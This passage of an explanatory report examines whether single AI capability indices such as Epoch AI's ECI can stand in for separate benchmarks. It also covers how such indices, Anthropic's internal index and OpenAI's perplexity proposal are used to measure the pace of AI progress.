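Krsteski and colleagues also found that a single factor explained 55% of the variation across 55 models when they grouped the benchmarks into five types of work. For individual benchmarks, it explained only 25% to 34%, depending on how many models a benchmark had to cover to be included. The lower figures probably understate how much the benchmarks have in common, because they replaced missing scores with each benchmark's average, which weakens correlations between benchmarks.

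## Whether one number can stand in for separate tests

Anyone who compares models by their ECI alone assumes that the separate tests would rank them in much the same order. Krsteski and colleagues' single factor left at least 45% of the variation in scores unexplained, so the assumption is only partly right.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI tested whether models rank similarly on different tests by comparing pairs of benchmarks from a set of 15. At least five models had taken both tests in each pair. For each pair it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same field and 0.68 for tests in different fields, so a model's rank on one test predicted its rank on a test in another field almost as well as on a test in the same field.

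Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. In this invented example, nine models take a coding test and a mathematics test:

| Released | Models | Rank in coding | Rank in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2025 | D, E, F | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 2024 | G, H, I | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The rank correlation across all nine models is 0.8, but the two tests rank the models from any one year in opposite orders. Treating one test as a substitute for the other would badly mislead a buyer choosing among A, B and C. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in a similar order, while the reading test Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024.

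High correlations also mean that one number can summarise most of the differences between models. If every pair among n benchmarks had the same correlation r, a single weighted average of the scores would capture (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n of the variation. With 15 benchmarks and Epoch AI's overall median correlation of 0.73, the share is 75%. Studies of Artificial Analysis's data give similar shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve tests and a single component that captured 79% of the variation. These shares follow mostly from the correlations, so they also depend on how far apart in age the models are.

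### What was left after general capability

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham looked at what remains once that common pattern is removed. Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

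Burnham took the scores behind an early ECI with 39 benchmarks, kept the benchmarks created since 2023 and the models with at least eight scores, and filled the gaps with estimates from the five nearest neighbours. The first principal component captured about half the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it works much like a plain average. Filling gaps from similar cases tends to reinforce a pattern that is already strong, whereas filling them with averages, as Krsteski and colleagues did, weakens it.

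The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce, and Burnham calls it borderline significant. It has positive weights on tests in which models act as agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five highest scorers on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, with GPT-5 last.

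Burnham describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in either world. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

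In the deep world, a high index is good evidence that a model will do well on untested kinds of tasks, but in the contingent world it is good evidence only for tasks that developers have worked on.

### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

For its single-field versions of the ECI, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values in the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one field. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in that field.

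Suppose a model with a general ECI of 155 takes a mathematics test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts a score of 62%. If the model scores 73%, the score predicted for a model at 160, the test suggests a mathematics ECI of 160. The model is then as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, and it must perform below the 155 level on some other tests.

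Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies this method to Anthropic's models. Most generations of Claude had a higher software ECI than general ECI, including the recent models as of May 2026. Their mathematics ECI was lower than their general ECI, but the gap had shrunk to less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. On a test with a slope of 0.1, one point changes the expected score by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the general index was a good substitute for a mathematics index for these two models.

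The comparison understates any specialisation because the general index includes the software tests. If three of a model's twelve equally informative scores are in software, and its software ECI is 4 points above its general ECI, its other nine scores average 1.3 points below the general ECI. The gap between software and everything else is therefore 5.3 points. The comparison's result agrees with Burnham's second component, but the two analyses aren't independent because both use Epoch AI's collection of scores.

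Epoch AI's indices for separate fields cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics or at software. Epoch AI gives the two anchor models the same values in every field, so all the fields rise at the same overall pace.

Cybersecurity needed a different approach because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI added 34 such tests, refitted the whole index with its older method, and calculated models' capabilities from their cybersecurity scores. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity ECI but no general one.

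### Studies that find more than one dimension

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns applied factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but allows each test to have its own errors, to the scores of 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard. The scores covered 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. On the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests share, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it.

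Kearns then changed the analysis in two ways. One was to convert scores to a scale that corrects for guessing and stretches out differences near the top and bottom. The other was to add model size as an influence on the factors. With both changes the dominant factor disappeared, and Kearns concluded that size explained it. The intermediate version, with converted scores but without size, suggests otherwise:

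| Scores | Model size included | Share of each large factor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Converted | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Converted | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Converting the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The split also does not rule out a general ability, because the method allows the factors to correlate, and correlated factors can share a general ability. A simpler calculation gives better evidence that size does not explain all the agreement between tests. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

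Kearns's factors also predicted scores on a held-out test slightly better than principal components did, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). All 19 tests are multiple-choice puzzles from one collection, so the results are weak evidence about coding agents or office work.

Earlier factor analyses that Kearns reviews disagree about the number of dimensions. Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but their statistical model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index of fit for which 0.90 is the usual minimum. Ilić and Gignac looked in 591 models for the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. They could not find the same ones, and settled on a general factor that explained 66% of the variation plus a smaller one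 for knowledge and reading. Ruan and colleagues used three components to predict performance on new tasks, the first of which captured about 80% of the variation.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for when to stop counting. Zhu used a strict rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce, and found one factor among Artificial Analysis's tests as of July 2026. Four of the twelve tests imitate paid work, but they did not form a separate factor under this rule. Scores on the one factor rose with release date. After Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the common variation (calculated with three factors) fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 model configurations, the data were also compatible with no fall.

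Zhu then tried to predict each of the four work-related tests from the other eleven tests. Release date and model size explained 46% of the variation in the held-out scores, the average of the other tests explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. The four-point gain from using three factors was real but small, and it reversed with a different family of prediction methods. A single number, the average, therefore accounted for most of the explained variation. These results may overstate how well all the methods predict, because the eleven predictors always included the other three work-related tests.

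### A model with four axes and human test-takers

Comparing people with models makes the limits of a single scale more obvious. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but guess at the science questions in GPQA, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. No single ranking can match both results. The September 2026 version of the independent four-axis reconstruction of the ECI therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models.

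Each benchmark has a positive weight for each ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the axes after the tests with the most distinctive weights:

| Axis | Tests that define it | Best models in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
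| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Not tested |

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-axis version. This is good evidence that comparing humans and models together takes more than one dimension, but weaker evidence that comparing models alone does, because much of the conflict between tests comes from the human groups. Much of the science result also reflects breadth of recall. Skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, but this doesn't mean they are worse at research than a model from 2023.

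The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the researchers must estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit settled on different sets of ability axes. The researchers then assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. With these assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes, but four still placed the human groups differently, ranking the best models lower than average people in fluid intelligence instead of higher. The evidence that there are several axes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any model's position on them relative to people.

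### Six leaders on nine tests

Artificial Analysis's version 5 shows how much a total can hide even when one firm runs every test. Artificial Analysis reported these leaders at launch:

| Test | Leading model | Leader's score | Leader's total on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | 58 |
| HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 58 |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 58 |
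| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 57 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 57 |
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 (Elo) | 55 or less |
| AutomationBench-AA | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 50 |
| GDP.pdf | Muse Wonder Full | 33% | 50 or less |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest total but leads on only three tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind it overall but ahead of every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A company that used the total to choose a model for command-line work would have missed the best performer on the most relevant test.

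We would expect some changes of leader by chance among models of similar strength. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a score of 67% has a standard error of 5.8 points. Chance is a poor explanation for Kimi's score, though. Kimi trailed Opus by at least 16 points on four of the other tests. If its true deficit on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were also 16 points, chance would have to account for almost three standard errors. Kimi may be better at this kind of task, or its developers may have trained it for this public test. Either way, a single ability level can't account for all of its results.

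The score on a single test inside the index can hide differences too. Opus leads Astra by four points on HLE-Diamond, which is half reasoning questions and half knowledge questions. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half, so Opus's whole lead comes from the knowledge half, where it scored 58% and Astra scored 50%. Someone who needs a model for reasoning and can look up facts elsewhere has no reason to prefer Opus on this evidence.

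### When the substitution works

Ranking models that are far apart is the easiest case. The ECI's own assumptions allow a rough calculation of how often the higher-rated of two models would also score higher on one particular test. Take a test with WeirdML's slope of 0.08, a difficulty midway between the two models, and the noise that Epoch AI considers typical of a benchmark:

| Gap in ECI | Expected scores | Chance that the higher-rated model scores higher |
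|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 48% and 52% | 61% |
| 5 points | 45% and 55% | 76% |
| 10 points | 40% and 60% | 92% |
| 24 points (GPT-4 to GPT-5) | 28% and 72% | over 99% |

When two models' index values differ by two points, the model with the higher index has only slightly more than a 50% chance of scoring higher on this test. On a test with ARC-AGI's steeper slope of 0.21, the chance rises to 77%. Both estimates assume that the index values are exact, so the real chances for close models are lower.

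An index can also predict scores that nobody has measured. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, about 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They repeatedly hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. In a more realistic test, they learned the pattern only from older models and predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from five known scores each. The median error was 4.8 points.

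Their predictor gives each model an overall level plus two further factors, because one factor was not enough and a third made predictions worse. In a separate analysis of the completed scores, the leading factor was general capability, and the next separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. Burnham found a different division, which suggests that general capability is a more stable finding than the factors that come after it.

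Predictions with a median error of 4.6 points are accurate enough for deciding whether an expensive test is worth running, but not for choosing between close competitors. Half of them miss by more than 4.6 points, and the top two models on HLE-Diamond are four points apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that predicted scores kept 92.1% of pairwise rankings, but this figure allows a five-point margin on the true scores. A predicted score also estimates what a developer would probably report, so like a published score it may include the benefit of contamination or a favourable harness.

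### When it fails

Rankings of closely matched models can depend on the index used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, relied mainly on the ECI and repeated its analysis on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, and on Artificial Analysis's index. Two of its three main findings had the same direction on all three scales. The other held on the ECI and Chatbot Arena but not on Artificial Analysis's index.

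Someone choosing a model for one task should start with tests of that task, as Kimi's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 illustrates. They should also consider price, which a capability index leaves out. In version 5, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and Opus scored 58, but Artificial Analysis calculated that Sol cost $1.27 per task and Opus $10.04.

Relying on an index is riskiest when the aim is to detect a dangerous specialised skill. Averaging is useful for removing the peculiarities of individual tests, but it can also hide such a skill. Suppose a new model is 30 ECI points better than its predecessor at cyberattacks and no better at anything else. If two of its 40 equally informative scores came from cybersecurity tests, its general ECI would rise by only 1.5 points, well within the usual margin of error. With no cybersecurity tests, it would not rise at all. Epoch AI's general index includes almost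 no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch needed 34 extra benchmarks to build a cybersecurity version.

### Whether an index was meant for this

Defenders can reply that nobody designed the indices for these uses. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain", and it publishes field-specific versions for readers interested in one skill. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that running a benchmark can be useful even when its score is predictable, because it can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data. Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of what distinguishes models, but that leaderboards should still report the tests separately.

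This reply answers the objection about specialised skills. It is less convincing about models with close scores, because companies do cite small leads on a general index without repeating the warning in the documentation.

Sceptics doubt that an index measures a single quantity. The newsletter Notes from the Circus accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as Charles Spearman reported in 1904, but denies that this proves a single quantity underlies their scores. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the same correlations appear if separate abilities help one another develop. Burnham's contingent world is a similar possibility for AI, in which the correlations come from developers' spending rather than from abilities helping one another.

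A related objection is that equal distances on the scale may not represent equal differences in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the statistical model determines the size of each step, so going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Ho and colleagues' result that a straight line did as well as the S-shaped curve supports this objection.

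The order of two models can depend on the theory behind the score. Jo and Wilson, in their *Position* paper on theories of capability, note that item response theory can assign different abilities to two models with the same accuracy. Suppose two questions on a test separate strong models from weak ones sharply and two barely do. Model X answers only the first two correctly, and model Y only the other two. Both score 50%, so a plain average treats them as equal, but an item response model that accounts for how sharply each question separates models rates X higher. The evaluator has to decide what capability means before either result can be called right.

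These objections do not undermine every use of an index. Predicting a missing score or ranking GPT-5 above GPT-4 requires only that scores on different tests stay correlated, whatever the reason. Claiming that one model is twice as far ahead as another, or that progress has doubled in speed, also requires equal distances on the index to represent equal differences in capability.

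## Using an index to measure how fast AI is improving

Epoch AI reports that the best models improved on its index, the ECI, by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, which is nearly twice as fast.

No single benchmark can show whether the rate of AI improvement has changed, because scores on any one test stay near zero, climb for a year or two and then flatten, even if ability rises at a constant rate. Evaluators have to link tests of different difficulty, as Ho and colleagues did. Their linked series rose in a roughly straight line, and they suggested watching it for sudden accelerations, which some researchers expect once AI systems can automate AI research.

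An index that mainly covers recent models has a similar limit. *Frontier Lag* could check its findings against Artificial Analysis's index for only 55% of its 18,574 papers.

### Where the change of pace shows up

A common way to look for a break in the trend is a two-piece linear fit of record-setting models' scores against their release dates, with one line before a chosen date and another after it. The analyst repeats the fit for many dates and picks the date that leaves the smallest errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement is evidence of a break only if it is larger than chance would produce in a series without one.

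The early rate of 8 points a year depends on data that Epoch AI extended back to December 2021 for this analysis, and Epoch warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. At that rate, the frontier would have risen by almost 19 points between December 2021 and April 2024. If the earliest models' scores should have been 5 points lower, and this error shrank steadily to zero by April 2024, the early rate would be about 10 points a year, and progress would have sped up by about 50% instead of nearly 90%.

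Uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone could change the estimated rate of improvement almost as much. In the September 2026 data, the best score rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or 1.3 points a year. But GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were at the bottom of that range, the rate would have been 6.4 points a year.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI divided the models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting models of each type:

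| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 10, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 13, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 |
| Period | March 2023 to February 2025 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
| Rate of improvement | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Value of the line in mid-September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |

The line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. The first reasoning models therefore brought a one-off jump as well as a faster pace. Forcing the two lines to meet would make part of the jump look like faster progress.

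If the newer trend holds, a record-setting model at the start of 2027 would have an ECI of about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. That range spans more than eight months of progress. The interval accounts for uncertain scores and for models that fall above or below the trend line, but not for another break in the trend.

### How the choice of scale changes the speed-up

The claim that progress nearly doubled also treats every ECI point as an equal step, which is an assumption built into the formula's use of log odds. In this invented example, the best score on one test doubles every year:

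| Year | Best score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | | |
| 2 | 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 40% | 20 | 0.98 |

Progress was twice as fast in the second interval as in the first when measured in percentage points, but only 21% faster in log odds. Both scales rank the three years in the same order, and the scores alone can't show on which scale equal steps represent equal improvements in capability.

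Epoch AI says METR's time horizons follow a similar pattern to the index, with a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a relationship in which the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with capability. If it held exactly, both measures would speed up by the same proportion. The gap between 40% and the index's nearly 90% may come from unequal steps on one of the scales, or from the different models and periods that the two series cover. The evidence that progress accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it accelerated.

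### Anthropic's internal index and its slope test

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, so the company looks for a doubling of the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. It introduced an index for this purpose in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on tests and risks published with the model).

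Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and combined Epoch AI's public scores with its own results. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from the public set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. To calculate the trend, Anthropic used each Claude model's best configuration and excluded models that did not set a new record. It then chose a breakpoint and divided the slope after it by the slope before it. It repeated this for three breakpoints, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

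A single jump could produce most of that range. A comment on the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. There Anthropic put the earlier trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. If the earlier models lay exactly on the line, the ratio would be

1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × t)

where t is the number of years between the breakpoint and Mythos Preview. As an illustration, these are the ratios if the breakpoints were Anthropic's three preceding leading models on Epoch AI's index:

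| Breakpoint | Time until Mythos Preview | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 6.2 months | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.4 months | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 months | 3.6 |

The jump is the same size in every row, and only the length of the later period differs. A ratio of 3.6 therefore doesn't mean that progress will continue at 3.6 times the old rate. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't know whether the new slope would last.

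Anthropic also argued that AI had not caused the bend. The people behind the main advances said in interviews that they had worked without significant help from AI, though outsiders can't check this because the details are confidential. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. METR suspects the staff's estimates were too high, which would strengthen this argument.

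Later models did not continue the steep slope. Opus 4.7 was about one point above the old line, and Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives these values, which can be compared with Epoch AI's public ones. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards.

| Model | Anthropic's index (95% interval) | Epoch AI's index (90% interval) |
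|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (June 2026) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) | 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7) |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | no score |

Anthropic now describes Mythos Preview as a one-time event that moved the trend line up without changing its slope. The scores fit that description. Mythos 5.1 came twelve weeks after Mythos 5 and scored 2.5 points higher, a pace of about 11 points a year. If the pace had doubled from 13.6 points a year, the gain would have been about 6 points. The intervals are 9 to 11 points wide, but errors in shared tests probably shift all three models' scores in the same direction, so the differences between models should be more reliable than the intervals suggest.

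### Why Anthropic's trend is hard to check

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The two indices above, for example, rank Opus 5 and the June model in opposite orders. The disagreement is well within the margins of error, but it affects the trend line. Opus 5 set a record on Anthropic's scale but not on Epoch AI's, where it would be left out of the line.

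The internal and public results are also only weakly linked. Anthropic says that few models and tests have results in both sets, and that its scores are therefore not directly comparable to Epoch AI's. An error in those links could move Claude models up or down relative to their rivals, but it would affect the slope test less, because stretching the whole scale evenly changes both slopes by the same factor. The test is more vulnerable to errors that affect only part of the scale, such as those caused by new internal benchmarks that happen to be easy for the newest models.

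The post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. It also mentions that the jump may have come from Mythos Preview being larger than the trend would predict. In that case, progress would return to a slower pace once model size returned to the trend, which is broadly what the later cards report.

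Epoch AI's public index gives a rough outside check, although it has no general score for Mythos Preview. Claude's best public score rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, then by 7.5 points in the four months to Fable 5, or about 22 points a year. That is 1.4 times the earlier rate, a smaller acceleration than Anthropic found. Given the margins of error on both models' scores, the latest gain could plausibly have been 4 points, which would mean no acceleration.

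### A price index built on ten linking tests

A capability scale can also help measure price trends. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast AI models are getting cheaper after adjusting for quality. Developers often release a better model at about the old price, so an index that tracks each existing model's price changes little. Between January 2025 and July 2026, such an index fell by about 7% a year, while Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell by about 40% a year.

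Zhu fits a formula much like Epoch AI's to 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks, in two stages. The first stage uses only ten anchor benchmarks, which have scores for 480 of the models. The second holds the difficulties and slopes of those ten fixed while it estimates everything else. Each anchor needs at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and must still distinguish between the later models. This design prevents a new test with few results from distorting the scale, but any fault in an anchor affects all the other estimates.

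Zhu then looked for anchors on which models from some years scored better or worse than their ability predicted, which is a possible sign of contamination. Six of the nine anchors that could be checked showed this pattern. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of 496 models (correlation 0.998), but it made the measured fall in prices slower. The price index fell by 29% to 59% a year, depending on the anchors and on how the calculation treated errors in the ability estimates. With the treatment of error Zhu had planned, the effect of removing the six anchors was small enough to be chance.

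An invented example shows how two scales can agree on the order of models and disagree on prices. Last year model L cost $1 and the stronger model M cost $2 for the same amount of text. This year a new model, N, costs $1 and has an ability between theirs. Each step up in ability multiplies the price by a constant factor, so the spacing of L and M determines what N would have cost last year:

| | Ability of L | Ability of N | Ability of M | N's price at last year's rates | Quality-adjusted fall |
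|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | $1.87 | 46% |
| Scale 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | $1.37 | 27% |

Similarly, in Zhu's data, removing the six anchors barely changed how much the models on sale had improved but roughly halved the extra price buyers paid per unit of ability. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence for a stable trend, but evaluators who defend an index usually report only the ranking.

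Zhu also estimated the price of a completed task, which can rise while the price per token falls, because reasoning models use more tokens. Here even the direction of the trend depends on the time window over which Zhu compares prices:

| Time window for comparing prices | First month of the series | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
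| 7 months | September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13 months | March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

All three intervals are consistent with no change. An earlier version of the paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling, but Zhu has withdrawn that result. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026. About two thirds of the observations apply those counts to earlier months, so those observations can't reflect any change in how many tokens a model used.

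### The few results that join one period to the next

Epoch AI, Anthropic and Zhu all rely on a small number of results to link old tests to new ones. Evaluators add hard tests when scores on the old ones saturate, so few models have informative scores on both.

One poor result on a test that links old and new benchmarks could distort the index. GPT-5 scored 25.9% on SWE-bench Pro under tight limits and 41.8% in the main results. Suppose the test has a slope of 0.1 and GPT-5 is the only model that links it to the older tests. With GPT-5 fixed at 150, the lower score gives the test a difficulty of 160.5 and the higher score gives 153.3. Switching between the two scores would move every newer model whose position depends on this test by about 7 points, which is about half a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate. If evaluators tested GPT-5 under the tight limits and its successors under generous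 ones, the index would show a false acceleration.

A real index has many links, which reduces the effect of any one error. But the links are thinnest at the two ends of the series, as the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's data show:

| Model | Release | ECI | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 17.8 points |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 9.3 points |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 2.8 points |
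| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 6.4 points |

This pattern arises partly because the intervals measure distance from the two anchor models. It is still a problem for estimating a trend, since the first and last points have the most influence on the slope of a line. Anthropic says the uncertainty at the top also arises because most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview.

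Zhu found the opposite, that the strongest fifth of models had the most precise estimates. This is partly because the formula assumes that scores are equally noisy in log odds at every level. A score of 97% on a saturated test then counts as much as a score of 50% on a new one, so precision depends mainly on how many scores a model has, and leading models have the most. Zhu acknowledges that the formula can't account for saturation, so Anthropic's account of the frontier is more credible.

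Evaluators can improve the recent end of a trend by writing harder tests and running the previous generation of models on them, but the early end is harder to improve. Seven of Zhu's ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so there are almost no models from before those anchors were published to compare with later ones. Developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the ten anchors, and Zhu notes that no later public record can replace those results.

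## Perplexity: OpenAI's proposal for a measure that does not need replacing

Indices need linking tests because few tasks suit both a model from 2022 and one from 2026. Predicting the next piece of a text is an exception, since any language model can attempt it and evaluators can give every generation the same text. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies track their progress this way. OpenAI published results for models going back to GPT-3.5, and Pachocki suggested that companies also use the measure to set shared limits on future models.

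### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, evaluators look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(probability) over all tokens in the text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Lower values are better for both.

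In this invented example, two models predict the rest of a sentence that begins "She put the", and each word counts as one token:

| Next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 10% | 30% |
| on | 50% | 60% |
| the | 80% | 90% |
| stove | 25% | 50% |
| **Loss** | 1.15 | 0.63 |
| **Perplexity** | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Model A's perplexity of 3.2 means that it was about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among three equally likely words.

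Both models' best guess for the third word was right, so a test of accuracy would score them equally on it. Model B still has a lower loss on that word because it gave the word a higher probability. A model's loss can therefore keep improving after its best guesses are correct, and scores don't pile up at 100%. The loss can't reach zero, though, because that would require certainty about every token, and writers make choices that nobody can foresee. For a random digit, the best any model can do is give each digit 10%, for a loss of 2.3.

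### OpenAI's figures

The table converts OpenAI's figures into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token, assuming that the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
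| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that produced new mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

These small differences compound with every token. Over 100 tokens of code, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

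OpenAI measured all these figures on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI staff quoted in the online notes *GPT 4.5* say the code is a good test because it has never been public, so a model can't score well by remembering it. Pachocki says he chose this measure because OpenAI relies on it most. He concedes that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what the company trained them on.

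*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 would take five or six months at the newer rate and around three years at the older one. The steep line covers less than a year, so it is weaker evidence of a lasting trend than the long, flat one before it.

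Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

### Why Pachocki prefers perplexity, and the limits he proposes

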